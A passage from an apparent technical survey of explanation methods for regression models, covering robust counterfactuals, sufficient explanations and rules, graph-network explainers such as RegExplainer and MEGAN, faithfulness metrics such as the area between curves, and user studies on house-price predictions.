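where w_t sets the importance of each step. The user can exclude influences that nobody controls, such as the weather. Each forecast feeds into the next, so errors can build up, which is one reason why Kinjo changes only the most recent steps. The method looks back at a period that is already over, to find out which advertising would have brought sales to the target. Using it for planning would require further assumptions, because the original future values of the outside influences aren't yet available for comparison.

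### Targets that survive small errors

People rarely carry out a recommended change exactly. With a classifier, a loan applicant can often allow for this by earning a little more than the counterfactual requires. In regression with a target value, going further can push the output past the target. A robust counterfactual then has to lie where the model's output is close to the target and changes little when the inputs vary slightly.

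Kinjo (2026), in *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations*, measures what this costs. The method first draws many candidates, with probabilities proportional to

exp(−(f(c) − y*)² − d(x, c)),

where y* is the target. The most probable candidate is the one that Wachter and colleagues' formula would choose with λ = 1. A more cautious rule adds small random errors to each candidate and picks the one with the lowest average loss in its worst 10% of outcomes.

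In a simulation with ten features, Kinjo set the target at the 90th percentile of the outcomes. Minimising the formula directly gave a counterfactual at a distance of 1.47, and its prediction stayed close enough to the target in 54% of random perturbations. The cautious rule raised this to 97.5%, but its counterfactual was 3.25 away. Some of that extra distance may be unnecessary, because the rule doesn't use distance to choose among the candidates it has drawn. When Kinjo drew the candidates using three similarly accurate models, the cautious choice was 2.84 away and its prediction stayed close enough 95% of the time.

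These figures come from a single starting input. The trade-off was similar in a second test, which used Japanese search data for the manga *One Piece* and averaged results over 110 starting months. With two features, the cautious rule raised the success rate from 49% to 76% and the distance from 19 to 29 points on the 100-point search scale. Averaging the candidates instead worked poorly. In a two-feature simulation, the average fell between the starting input and the main group of good solutions and never met the target after a perturbation.

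### Whether a target makes the explanation harder to understand

In their survey of explanation methods for engineers, *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) consider counterfactuals less straightforward and often less intuitive for regression because there is no natural class boundary to cross. They add that counterfactuals could still be very useful for problems such as reliability analysis. In those problems, the application supplies a boundary, such as the stress at which a beam fails. A homeowner's minimum selling price is also a boundary of this kind. The lack of a meaningful target, rather than the numerical output, therefore makes a regression counterfactual unintuitive.

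Counterfactual explanations for classifiers can also be misleading. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of a bank that uses a random forest, a model made of many decision trees. A counterfactual recommends that an applicant work more hours, but working even more than that reverses the decision again, when the applicant would naturally assume it was also enough.

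Reporting the counterfactual's predicted value can limit such surprises. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) analyses classifiers with a numerical score and finds that the class of one counterfactual generally gives no information about any other input. If there is a limit on how steeply the score can change, reporting the counterfactual's score also gives information about nearby inputs. Suppose a model's predicted house price can't change by more than 3,000 dollars per square metre, and a counterfactual with 120 square metres has a predicted price of 240,000 dollars. An otherwise identical house with 122 square metres must then have a predicted price between 234,000 and 246,000 dollars. A user who knows only that the counterfactual's predicted price is above 220,000 dollars can't tell whether the larger house's is too.

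Few users know how steep their model can be, and a model made of decision trees has no limit on its steepness. Users can still ask for counterfactuals at several targets, as Ha and Bender did for one face and Spooner and colleagues did for one taxi trip. If 10% had been the only target, the shorter trip would have looked like a simple recommendation. The 20% result shows that the model doesn't treat distance consistently.

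## Explanations that select part of the input or state a rule

A counterfactual describes a change that would give a different output. Other explanations pick out a part of the input that is enough to keep the output as it is, whatever happens to the rest. Researchers call such a part a sufficient explanation. For a classifier, it has to keep the class the same. Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, look for a formula φ such that

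φ(x) ⇒ κ(x) = c

for every input x, where κ is the classifier and c is the class. One of their formulas describes a region of ages and cholesterol levels in which a network's assessment of heart-attack risk can't change.

In regression, the same condition would require the prediction to stay at exactly the same number, which almost no part of an input can guarantee. Suppose a model predicts a house's price in thousands of dollars as 2 × area + 3 × garage + 0.8 × balcony. A house with 100 square metres, a garage and no balcony has a predicted price of 203. The table shows how the prediction can change when some features stay fixed and the garage or balcony may be present or absent.

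| Fixed features | Possible predictions | Within ±5 | Within ±1 | Exactly 203 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 200 to 203.8 | Yes | No | No |
| Area and garage | 203 to 203.8 | Yes | Yes | No |
| All three | 203 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"The area is enough" is therefore true within ±5 but false within ±1. With no tolerance, the explanation has to list every feature the model uses.

For a classifier, the decision boundary sets the tolerance. If the question is whether the price is above 150, the prediction can fall by 53 before the answer changes, so the explanation needs only the area. If the question is whether the price is above 201, the prediction can fall by only 2, and the explanation needs the garage as well. In both cases the prediction can rise by any amount without changing the answer. The user of a regression model has to choose the tolerance and usually wants it to apply in both directions.

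### Rules that hold with high probability

Anchors, a widely used method from 2018, explains a prediction with a rule, such as "income below 2,000 and no savings". Sarpong and Commey give its condition as

P( f(x′) = f(x) | A(x′) = 1 ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where A(x′) = 1 means that the input x′ satisfies the rule. The tolerance δ is a probability. It allows the rule to fail for some inputs, but it doesn't allow the output to be slightly different. *MAnchors* (2025), which speeds the method up, calls the probability on the left the rule's precision and the share of inputs that satisfy the rule its coverage. Anchors looks for the rule with the highest coverage among those that are precise enough.

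Suppose half of all houses have a garage and, independently, half have a balcony. The rule "area = 100" then has a precision of 25% if the prediction must be exactly 203, 50% if it must be within 1 of 203, and 100% if it must be within 5. If the balcony's size could be any number, the precision for an exact match would be zero.

Amoukou and Brunel (2021), in *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules*, note that Anchors is only available for classification. Their own method adds the missing output tolerance. For a set of features S, they calculate

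P( (Y − y)² ≤ t | X_S = x_S ),

the probability that the output Y stays close to its original value y when the features in S keep their values. A sufficient explanation is a set for which this probability is at least π, such as 90%, and which contains no smaller set that would do. The tolerance t is in squared units, so a user who wants ±5 has to enter 25.

Amoukou and Brunel estimate the probability with a random forest. When a tree splits on a feature outside S, they follow both branches, then look at the distribution of outputs among the training cases they reach. These outputs can be either a model's predictions or the observed outcomes. If they are observed outcomes, noise lowers the probability. The windmill described earlier had errors with a standard deviation of 80,000 dollars, so no set of features could keep its sale price within 20,000 dollars of the prediction 90% of the time.

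Amoukou and Brunel also expand each explanation into a rule by finding the largest range of values for which it still works. They require the probability to be high at every point in the range, which is stricter than Anchors, where only the average precision has to be high enough. In Anchors, a rule for areas from 80 to 100 square metres could reach 95% precision even if it fails for every house above 99 square metres.

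### Guarantees for every input

A probability may be too weak for safety-critical systems. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, look for a set of features A that guarantees

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ

for every x′ that has the same values as x in A and differs by at most ε in the other features. Here δ is an output tolerance. It is 0 for a classifier, and the user chooses it for a regression model.

Their algorithm goes through the features one at a time and uses a verifier, a program that proves properties of neural networks, to check whether the output could move by more than δ if this feature varied along with all those already released, meaning allowed to vary. If not, the feature is irrelevant and the algorithm releases it. Otherwise the feature becomes part of the explanation, and the verifier's counterexample is also a counterfactual. For the house with δ = 1, the algorithm could release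 the balcony, which changes the price by 0.8, but not the garage. The resulting explanation contains no unnecessary feature, but checking the features in a different order can produce a different, smaller set.

The user sets two tolerances, ε and δ, which largely determine how long the explanation is. If ε is small and δ is large, no feature is needed and the explanation is empty. If δ is close to zero, nearly every feature is needed. Wu and colleagues applied the method to a network for taxiing aircraft. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) applies a newer method to the same task to identify the features that keep the steering angle near its current value.

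Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Abductive Explanations for Boosted Regression Trees*, see the tolerance as an advantage. Classes usually have no distance between them, so a rule either preserves the class or doesn't. A regression rule can be more or less precise, so the user can accept a less precise rule to get a simpler one. In their example, a model offers a loan of 2,000 dollars to a married, self-employed applicant who earns 2,200 dollars a month. The last column of the table comes from working through the model's three small trees.

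| Interval the user asks for | Sufficient conditions | Loans the model can give |
|---|---|---|
| 1,750–2,250 | Income above 2,000, self-employed, married | 2,000–2,250 |
| 1,750–2,250 | Income above 2,000 but not above 3,000, self-employed | 2,000–2,100 |
| 1,500–2,500 | Income above 2,000 | 1,500–2,500 |

Doubling the width of the interval reduces the explanation to one condition. The rules in the first two rows are for the same request, but the second guarantees a much narrower range than the user asked for. Audemard and colleagues' second algorithm finds the range that any given rule guarantees, and it would make sense to report that range every time.

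Checking whether a rule is sufficient is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. In the reported experiments, though, both algorithms usually took a few seconds on models with up to 800 conditions.

Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, look for the smallest sufficient explanation, which is harder still. They study networks that add up separate components, each of which depends on only a few features. Even for these networks, finding the smallest explanation takes exponentially many calls to a verifier in the worst case. They make the problem manageable by finding the worst values of the released features separately for each component, even if the same feature then has different values in two components. The resulting explanation may keep more features than necessary, but it is still guaranteed to be sufficient.

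Refaeli and colleagues develop the method for classifiers and present regression as an extension. For a classifier with score F(x), the components' largest possible losses must add up to at most |F(x)|, the distance from the boundary. For a regression model, the largest possible increases must add up to at most δ, and so must the largest possible decreases. The mathematics extends to regression with little effort once someone has chosen δ.

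As with counterfactuals, the model's typical error is a sensible starting point for choosing the tolerance. If a model's predictions are usually wrong by 20,000 dollars, requiring an explanation to hold within 1,000 dollars adds features to reach a level of precision that the predictions don't have.

### The information bottleneck for graphs

Graph neural networks take a network of nodes and edges as input, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. An explanation often consists of a subgraph G′ that is supposed to be enough for the prediction Y. Many methods choose it with an objective called the graph information bottleneck:

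minimise I(G; G′) − α I(G′; Y).

Here G is the whole graph, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term keeps the subgraph small, the second keeps it informative, and α sets the balance between them.

Mutual information is hard to calculate, so the methods use an approximation. By definition,

I(G′; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | G′),

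where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the prediction and H(Y | G′) is the uncertainty that remains once the subgraph is known. H(Y) doesn't depend on the subgraph, so only the second term matters. For a classifier, the usual substitute for it is the cross-entropy −Σ p_c log p′_c, where p_c is the probability of class c for the whole graph and p′_c is its probability for the subgraph. It is low when the subgraph gives high probability to the same class.

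Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *RegExplainer*, argue that this doesn't extend to regression because Y is continuous and the cross-entropy becomes intractable. A regression network does output a single number and no probabilities, so the formula can't be used as it stands. But a simple assumption supplies the missing probabilities. If Y is normally distributed around the subgraph's prediction f(G′) with a fixed standard deviation σ, the negative log-likelihood of a value y is

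(y − f(G′))² / (2σ²) + ½ log(2πσ²).

The last term is constant, so minimising this expression means minimising the squared error. The average negative log-likelihood is never lower than H(Y | G′), even if the true distribution isn't normal. Squared error therefore gives a lower bound on I(G′; Y), though a loose one if the normality assumption is far off.

Under this assumption, an error of 10 incurs a penalty of 2 units if σ is 5 but only 0.02 if σ is 50. σ therefore acts as another output tolerance, which the user sets implicitly through the balance between size and accuracy. The same σ also applies to every graph, so an error of 10 incurs the same penalty for a prediction of 20 as for one of 2,000. A network that also predicts its own variance could let σ vary between graphs.

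Zhang and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with squared error in the classifier methods they tested, and their own method includes a squared-error term. The lack of cross-entropy in regression is therefore a smaller obstacle than they suggest. Their second objection, that f(G′) may not be a meaningful prediction, is more serious.

### When the subgraph is unlike the training data

A network trained on molecules of 20 to 30 atoms can make a wrong prediction for a five-atom fragment, even if the fragment contains everything that matters, because the training data had no molecules that small. Suppose the output falls from 8 to 3 for this reason. If the output is a classifier's score, the class stays the same and the fragment still looks sufficient. In regression, the drop counts as a large error, and the explanation method may reject the right fragment. Tests that delete features have a similar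 problem.

Zhang and colleagues measured this shift on four datasets. In BA-Motif-Volume, each random graph contains a house-shaped pattern, and the target is the sum of the numbers on the pattern's nodes. In BA-Motif-Counting, the target is the number of these patterns in the graph. Triangles contains 5,000 random graphs of 30 nodes, and the target is the number of triangles. Crippen contains 1,127 real molecules, with a chemical model's estimate of each atom's contribution to a property. The table gives root mean squared errors.

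| Dataset | Subgraph's prediction against the whole graph's | Whole graph's prediction against the true value | Subgraph's prediction against the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Motif-Volume | 1,427 | 131 | 1,432 |
| BA-Motif-Counting | 7.22 | 2.06 | 7.43 |
| Triangles | 12.40 | 5.28 | 12.38 |
| Crippen | 1.17 | 1.13 | 1.54 |

The error was almost eleven times as large for subgraphs on the first dataset, but only 36% larger on the real molecules. For random graphs like those in Triangles, always guessing the average would give an error of about 10.8, which is lower than the error for subgraphs. All four tasks are regression tasks, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a classifier's label would have stayed the same.

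### Mixing the subgraph into another graph

RegExplainer gives the subgraph new surroundings before the network sees it:

1. Pick two other graphs at random. The one that the network represents more like the target graph is the positive neighbour, and the other is the negative neighbour.
2. Find an explanatory subgraph in all three graphs. Remove it from each neighbour and put the target's subgraph in its place, with a few random connections.
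3. Run the network on both mixed graphs, which should look more like ordinary graphs than the bare subgraph does.

The method then trains the part that selects subgraphs with a contrastive loss,

L = −log [ exp(h₊ᵐ · h) / ( exp(h₊ᵐ · h₊) + exp(h₋ᵐ · h₋) ) ].

Each h is the list of numbers the network uses to represent a graph just before its final layers. The plain h represents the target, h₊ and h₋ the neighbours, and h₊ᵐ and h₋ᵐ the mixed graphs. The loss is low when a mixed graph is more similar to the target, whose subgraph it contains, than to the neighbour that supplied its surroundings. The full objective adds a penalty for large subgraphs and the squared error between the predictions for the target and the positive mixed graph.

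Zhang and colleagues justify the loss with a proof that contrastive losses of this type give a lower bound on mutual information. The standard form includes the numerator in the denominator, but their formula leaves it out, so the proof doesn't directly cover their loss.

Mixing reduced the shift from the whole graph's prediction by 72% on BA-Motif-Volume, 62% on BA-Motif-Counting, 34% on Triangles and 42% on Crippen. Mixing can't remove the shift unless the neighbour's remaining parts are irrelevant. For example, if the method fails to identify one house pattern in a neighbour, that pattern adds one to the count in the mixed graph.

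The main test compared the selected edges with those known to determine the target. The scores are areas under the ROC curve (AUCs), the probability that a relevant edge ranks above an irrelevant one. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. RegExplainer builds on an existing method, in this test either GNNExplainer or PGExplainer.

| Method | Volume | Counting | Triangles | Crippen |
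|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.418 | 0.527 | 0.479 | 0.426 |
| Attention | 0.512 | 0.521 | 0.441 | 0.502 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.501 | 0.505 | 0.500 | 0.497 |
| GNNExplainer + RegExplainer | 0.588 | 0.629 | 0.537 | 0.541 |
| PGExplainer | 0.470 | 0.798 | 0.511 | 0.448 |
| MixupExplainer | 0.471 | 0.868 | 0.663 | 0.499 |
| PGExplainer + RegExplainer | 0.758 | 0.989 | 0.739 | 0.553 |

RegExplainer improved both methods on every dataset, and removing the mixing, the contrastive loss or the squared error made the results worse each time. But the best score on real molecules was only 0.553, and the score of 0.758 on BA-Motif-Volume had a large standard deviation of 0.177 across runs. Two classifier methods also did well on BA-Motif-Counting when the only change was to use squared error. One of them, MixupExplainer, already mixes subgraphs into other graphs.

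The Triangles scores are hard to interpret because the network may not detect triangles. Graphs with more edges tend to have more triangles, and predicting the number of triangles from the number of edges alone would give an error of about 5.4, close to the network's 5.28. If the network mostly counts edges, a faithful explanation shouldn't single out the triangles, and one that did would get a high AUC despite being wrong.

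### Separate channels for raising and lowering a value

RegExplainer marks the important edges but doesn't show whether they raise or lower the prediction. *MEGAN* (Teufel, Torresi and colleagues, 2022) had already addressed this with a graph network that produces two explanations along with each prediction. One marks the parts of the graph that lower the predicted value relative to a reference value, usually the average of the training data, and the other marks the parts that raise it.

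Each channel gives every node an importance between 0 and 1, and the network uses these as weights to combine the nodes into a prediction. To give the channels their meanings, Teufel and colleagues also train each one to approximate the target from its importances alone. The lowering channel learns only from graphs below the reference value, and the raising channel only from graphs above it.

The network was tested on 5,000 artificial graphs with coloured nodes. Patterns of mostly red nodes raised the target by a fixed amount, and patterns of mostly blue nodes lowered it. The table gives average AUCs over 25 runs. Methods that produce a single explanation were scored against all the patterns together, and those with two channels were scored against the red and blue patterns separately.

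| Method | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| MEGAN, one channel | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| MEGAN, two channels | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| MEGAN, two channels, trained on the correct explanations | 0.99 | 0.99 |

GNNExplainer often highlighted only one of two opposing patterns. With two channels, MEGAN found both and assigned them to the right sides without having seen the correct explanations. It also predicted the target slightly better than the network behind the first two rows (R² of 0.95 versus 0.89), so part of its lead may come from being a better model. On about 10,000 real molecules, it mostly linked large carbon structures to low solubility in water and groups containing oxygen or nitrogen to high solubility, as chemists would expect.

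A mask with values between 0 and 1 can't show the direction of an effect. Teufel and colleagues argue that no single explanation can, but IG, LRP and Shapley values have signs and, unlike MEGAN's importances, can also give amounts in the unit of the output. MEGAN can't explain an existing model, and its reference value is fixed during training. Evidence meant for one channel sometimes appears in another, or the channels swap roles, so Teufel and colleagues advise switching off each channel after training to check that the prediction moves in the expected direction.

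*A Recipe for Causal Graph Regression*, from 2025, also uses contrastive learning. It adapts to regression methods that look for the subgraph that causes an outcome, which researchers had mostly developed for classification. It aims to make predictions more reliable on unfamiliar graphs, not to explain them. But it also reconsiders how much the rest of the graph helps to predict the target, which matters for RegExplainer because its mixing step treats that part as irrelevant. *RISE*, the 2025 method that shrinks a radius around each atom, avoids the mixing step by keeping all the atoms and removing only connections, although the resulting molecule may still be unlike the training data.

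## How explanation quality is tested when the output is a quantity

Researchers could score explanations from MEGAN and RegExplainer against patterns they had planted in artificial graphs. For most regression models, the correct explanation isn't known, so researchers usually change the features that an explanation ranks highest and see how the output changes.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) gave the two standard tests their present form in *RISE*, which shares only its name with the molecular method described earlier. The deletion test replaces an image's pixels with a constant value, starting with the most important, and plots the class probability against the proportion replaced. If the ranking is good, the probability drops sharply early on, so a small area under the curve is better. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy and restores the most important pixels first, so a large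 area is better.

A classifier gives both tests a fixed scale. The probability usually starts near 1 and ends near 0, and the important pixels are those whose removal lowers it. Hama and colleagues point out that none of this can be assumed in regression. The output can rise and fall several times as the features change. Neither end of the curve has to be near zero, so the area under it may mostly reflect the general level of the outputs. The two ends can also be almost equal, as in the two auctions where the bidders swapped bids of 1,100 and 900 and the price stayed the same.

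### The area between the curves

Hama and colleagues' answer is the area between the curves (ABC), which compares the output curve with a straight line between its own ends:

1. Choose two inputs, x and x′, and compute attributions for the change from f(x) to f(x′).
2. Rank the n features from the largest positive attribution to the most negative.
3. Change the features from their values in x to those in x′ one at a time, in that order, and record the output at all n + 1 points.
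4. Add up these outputs and subtract the corresponding sum for the straight line, (n + 1)/2 · (f(x) + f(x′)).

Suppose a model predicts a price of 100 (in thousands of dollars) for one house, and three features distinguish it from a second house. Changing these features one at a time to match the second house adds 50, adds 20 and subtracts 30, so the second house's predicted price is 140. A straight line from 100 to 140 has four evenly spaced points, one for the start and one for each change, and their values sum to 2 × (100 + 140) = 480.

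| Order of changes | Outputs | Sum | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| By signed effect: +50, +20, −30 | 100, 150, 170, 140 | 560 | 80 |
| By absolute size: +50, −30, +20 | 100, 150, 120, 140 | 510 | 30 |
| Reverse signed order: −30, +20, +50 | 100, 70, 90, 140 | 400 | −80 |

The insertion score is 80, as shown in the first row. For the deletion score, Hama and colleagues use the reverse order and measure the area below the line but above the curve, which is also 80 here. The two scores are always equal when the effects are additive. Both are in the unit of the output, and dividing by n gives an amount per feature.

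For an additive function, the score equals

ABC = Σ_j ( (n + 1)/2 − j ) · Δ_j,

where Δ_j is the effect of the feature in position j. In a random order, each feature's average position is (n + 1)/2, so its average contribution is zero. The six possible orders in the example score 80, 50, 30, −30, −50 and −80. Zero is therefore a natural mark for an explanation that knows nothing about the model.

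This fails when the inputs interact. In the two auctions, changing the first bid first gives prices of 1,100, 900 and 1,100, while changing the second bid first gives 1,100 throughout. The insertion scores are −200 and 0, so a random order averages −100 and the best order scores only 0. The deletion scores are 200 and 0, which average 100. Hama and colleagues prove that the sum of the two scores averages zero under random ordering, whatever the interactions, and they suggest using the sum when the tests disagree.

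When features interact, changing them in order of their Shapley values may not give the highest score either. Suppose three features would separately raise a price of 100 by 30, 20 and 10, but the first two overlap, so together they add 15 less than their sum. The Shapley values split this loss equally between the two, giving 22.5, 12.5 and 10. Changing the features in that order produces 100, 130, 135 and 145, for a score of 20. Leaving the second feature until last produces 100, 130, 140 and 145, for a score of 25, because the overlap lowers the total only once both features have changed. Because the test follows just one order and the Shapley value averages over all of them, a small shortfall doesn't mean the attribution is wrong.

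The Shapley order is always best if the model is an increasing function of a sum of separate effects. One example is a model that adds up effects on the log price and converts the result to dollars. IG also gives the best order for such models, as long as the function is differentiable.

### House prices and electron collisions

Hama and colleagues tested six attribution methods on two neural networks. The first predicted house prices in Bangalore from 38 features, 36 of them binary. They held out 391 of the 1,591 complete records for testing. The second network predicted the invariant mass of pairs of electrons in collisions at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, from 16 features such as momentum and charge. It had 2,000 test cases.

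Each case was compared with another real case that had similar features but a very different prediction. Mixing the features of two similar cases produces fewer unrealistic combinations, and a large gap between their predictions leaves more to explain.

The table gives average ABC scores, in tens of millions of rupees for the houses and in gigaelectronvolts (GeV) for the collisions. Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values for any model, DeepLIFT is a faster method related to IG, and LIME fits a simple linear model around the input.

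| Method | Houses, insertion | Houses, deletion | Collisions, insertion | Collisions, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 0.628 | 0.423 | 18.5 | 16.8 |
| IG | 0.572 | 0.422 | 18.3 | 16.3 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.548 | 0.425 | 18.1 | 16.6 |
| LIME | 0.499 | 0.395 | 17.3 | 15.8 |
| Input × gradient | 0.206 | 0.185 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| Gradient | −0.093 | −0.098 | −1.3 | 0.2 |
| Random order | −0.020 | −0.023 | −0.4 | −0.3 |

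Kernel SHAP was best overall, and IG reached between 91% and nearly 100% of its score. IG was also much faster. For the houses, it used 500 points on the path between the two inputs, while Kernel SHAP used 120,000 samples. IG scored this well even though its path runs through impossible values of the binary features, such as 0.5 for whether a house has a lift.

This is good evidence that some methods developed for classifiers need only a sensible reference input to rank regression features well. But the plain gradient did no better than chance, which makes sense because it measures sensitivity and ignores the other house. A small house has a positive gradient for area, but its area lowers its price relative to a larger one.

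Hama and colleagues got less encouraging results when they retrained the network after replacing the features that Kernel SHAP or IG ranked highest with averages or most common values. The error rose in almost a straight line as they replaced more features, so losing the supposedly important ones did about as much damage as losing the others. Ranking by absolute size barely beat ranking by sign, although only size should matter for accuracy. The retrained network may have recovered the missing information from other features, which seems likely for the collision data because only 8 of its 16 features are independent. Retraining also tests which features are necessary for accuracy in general, rather than which ones drove a single prediction.

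### The right order with the wrong amounts

ABC uses attributions only to rank the features. If the correct values are 50, 20 and −30, an explanation with values of 45, 5 and −10 gets the same score of 80. It also satisfies completeness, since both sets add up to 40. But the owner of the house would see the second feature valued at $5,000 instead of $20,000.

Sarpong and Commey list completeness as a separate test of faithfulness and note that methods designed to satisfy it pass trivially. Checking the attributed amounts requires a reference to compare them with, such as the known wind-turbine losses, or Shapley values if one accepts them as the standard.

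### Ranking by size instead of sign

*BEExAI* (Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry, 2024), a software library and benchmark covering about 50 datasets, ranks features for regression by the absolute value of their attributions, the opposite choice from Hama and colleagues. Sithakoul and colleagues argue that a regression output can approach its target through positive and negative contributions that offset each other, so a feature with a large effect is important whether that effect is positive or negative. For the same reason, they measure the absolute change in the prediction.

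Two of their measures are comprehensiveness, the change in the prediction after replacing the top features (higher is better), and sufficiency, the error that remains after keeping only those features (lower is better). On a dataset of diamond prices, Sithakoul and colleagues found that signed rankings gave less satisfactory curves for both. The house example shows that this doesn't always happen. The table explains the price of 140 relative to 100 and takes the top two features.

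| Ranking | ABC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| By signed effect | 80 | 70 | 30 |
| By absolute size | 30 | 20 | 20 |

Ranking features by the size of their effects does better only on sufficiency. The top two effects, +50 and −30, partly cancel, so replacing both features changes the prediction by only 20, compared with 50 for replacing the first alone. Measuring the absolute change in output can therefore make two influential features look unimportant.

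Whether to rank features by the size of their effect alone or to take its sign into account depends on what the user wants to know. Ranking by size suits an auditor who suspects that a model relies on a forbidden feature, because the auditor needs to find that feature whether it raises or lowers the output. An owner who wants to know what raised the price needs the signs.

Both approaches nevertheless favoured similar methods. For a neural network on the diamond data, sampled Shapley values scored 0.110 on comprehensiveness and 0.068 on sufficiency, while integrated gradients scored 0.105 and 0.068. Across all the datasets, which included classification tasks, sampled Shapley values ranked first for neural networks more than 59% of the time on each of four faithfulness measures, and no other method exceeded 12%.

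Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, used both signed and unsigned tests. They trained small networks on data about bike rentals, Californian house prices and wine quality, and explained 1,000 predictions from each. In the signed test, they reveal features in descending and then ascending order of attribution, and subtract the area under the second curve from the area under the first. Apart from scaling, the result equals the sum of Hama and colleagues' two scores, because the straight line cancels.

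Kernel SHAP had the highest signed score on all three datasets, and IG reached 81%, 95% and 91% of it. Both took 1 to 3 milliseconds per explanation on this data, so IG's speed matters mainly for models with many more features. Murphy and Shrestha's method, a version of IG that reveals each feature's value gradually, beat IG on two of the three datasets and gave more stable attributions, but took about 1.5 seconds.

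The most telling result is for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. On the California housing data, it had the highest comprehensiveness of the eight methods, 1.399 compared with 1.018 for Kernel SHAP. But its signed score was −0.393, so following its signs tended to move the prediction the wrong way. Someone who used only the unsigned test would have recommended SmoothGrad, even though it doesn't reliably distinguish features that raised the predicted price from those that lowered it.

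LIME also had negative signed scores on two of the datasets, although it came close to IG in Hama and colleagues' experiments. The results may differ because the two groups set LIME up differently, particularly in whether its scores measured slopes or contributions relative to a reference input.

Many evaluation tools still assume that the output is a class. Sithakoul and colleagues list Quantus, a library with 37 measures, as supporting only classification. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses a faithfulness measure from Quantus, chosen because it suits classification, and describes that measure's best score as complete alignment with the decision boundary.

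### What to replace the features with

All these tests need replacement values, and the choice of values can determine which method scores best. For a picture of an albatross, Hama and colleagues found that the same explanation had an area under the deletion curve of 0.27 when they replaced pixels with black and 0.98 when they replaced them with a blurred version of the picture.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves that even for linear models, the best feature ranking depends on how the test changes the features. If the test sets features to zero, the best ranking orders them by weight times value, as integrated gradients does with a zero baseline. If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1, the best ranking uses the weights alone, as the plain gradient does.

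The earlier house, with 120 square metres and two bathrooms, is valued at 2,000 dollars per square metre plus 10,000 per bathroom. Setting the area to zero lowers the price by 240,000 dollars, and setting the bathrooms to zero lowers it by 20,000. Adding noise, which averages 0.5, changes the price by 1,000 dollars for the area and 5,000 for the bathrooms. The first test therefore favours an explanation that ranks area above bathrooms, while the second favours the opposite ranking.

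A regression user can largely determine which replacement features the test should use by stating a reference value. If the question is why a wine scored 60 rather than 50, the test should replace its features with those of wines that the model rates at about 50. Using very poor wines would reward an explanation that ranks price first. Letzgus and colleagues scored XpertAI with this kind of replacement. They drew real cases with outputs at the reference value, averaged the results over several draws, and added the areas for the ascending and descending orders. They also divided by the distance between the case and its replacement.

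On Hama and colleagues' collision data, the ranking of LIME and input × gradient depended on the reference used for comparison. When cases were paired at random, LIME's insertion score was 27.0 and input × gradient's was 14.7. When the reference was the average of all features, LIME fell to 11.9 and input × gradient rose to 21.6, slightly ahead of IG. Kernel SHAP came first both times. The average input is physically impossible because its particles have almost no charge.

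Unrealistic mixtures of features can also distort a score. One random pair had an insertion score above 150 GeV, compared with an average of about 30 GeV for Kernel SHAP, because the network's output changed sharply in response to such a mixture. Both Kernel SHAP and IG correctly identified the features responsible, but the model's behaviour on such a mixture has little bearing on real collisions.

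Murphy and Shrestha point out that feature-replacement tests also favour methods that work by replacing features. Kernel SHAP is one of these, so part of its lead may come from its similarity to the test.

### Whether explanations help people

Tests on the model can't establish whether an explanation is useful to anyone. That requires tests with people, whose responses can be measured more finely when the output is a number than when it is a class. Suppose someone values a house at 250,000 dollars, sees a prediction of 300,000 and revises their estimate to 280,000. They have moved 60% of the way towards the model's prediction. With classes, a researcher could record only whether they switched to the model's answer.

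*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) reports this kind of shift for apartment prices, recording participants' estimates before and after they saw a model's prediction. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) reuses a similarly designed dataset by Guo and co-workers. Each participant valued 12 houses unaided, then revised the estimates with help from one of two models. The model came with no explanation, SHAP values, or SHAP values combined with a second method. Researchers know the sale prices, so they can check whether a revision made an estimate more accurate. In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), participants judged only whether a house's price would be low, medium or high, which gave up this advantage.

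In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 236 people into four groups. One group received no explanation of a model's house-price predictions, and each of the others received feature importance scores, a single counterfactual, or a counterfactual with a range of values for each feature.

Participants first saw a house's features, the model's prediction and, in three of the four groups, an explanation, then estimated the true price. Those shown counterfactual ranges made significantly smaller errors than those shown no explanation. Errors were also smaller with single counterfactuals (p = 0.08) and importance scores (p = 0.16), but not significantly. Röber and colleagues conclude that ranges are clearly superior, which is too strong because they found no significant differences between the three types of explanation.

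Participants then had to guess what the model would predict for houses, without seeing its predictions. None of the explanations made a significant difference. This task tests understanding more directly, since in the first task a person could do well just by staying close to the prediction on the screen.

In the last task, people chose between the model's estimate and their own. The group with counterfactual ranges chose the model significantly more often than the group without explanations, but not when the researchers hid three of the ten features. Relying on the model was generally sensible in this study because people made larger errors on their own. With a worse model, the same increase in trust could do harm.

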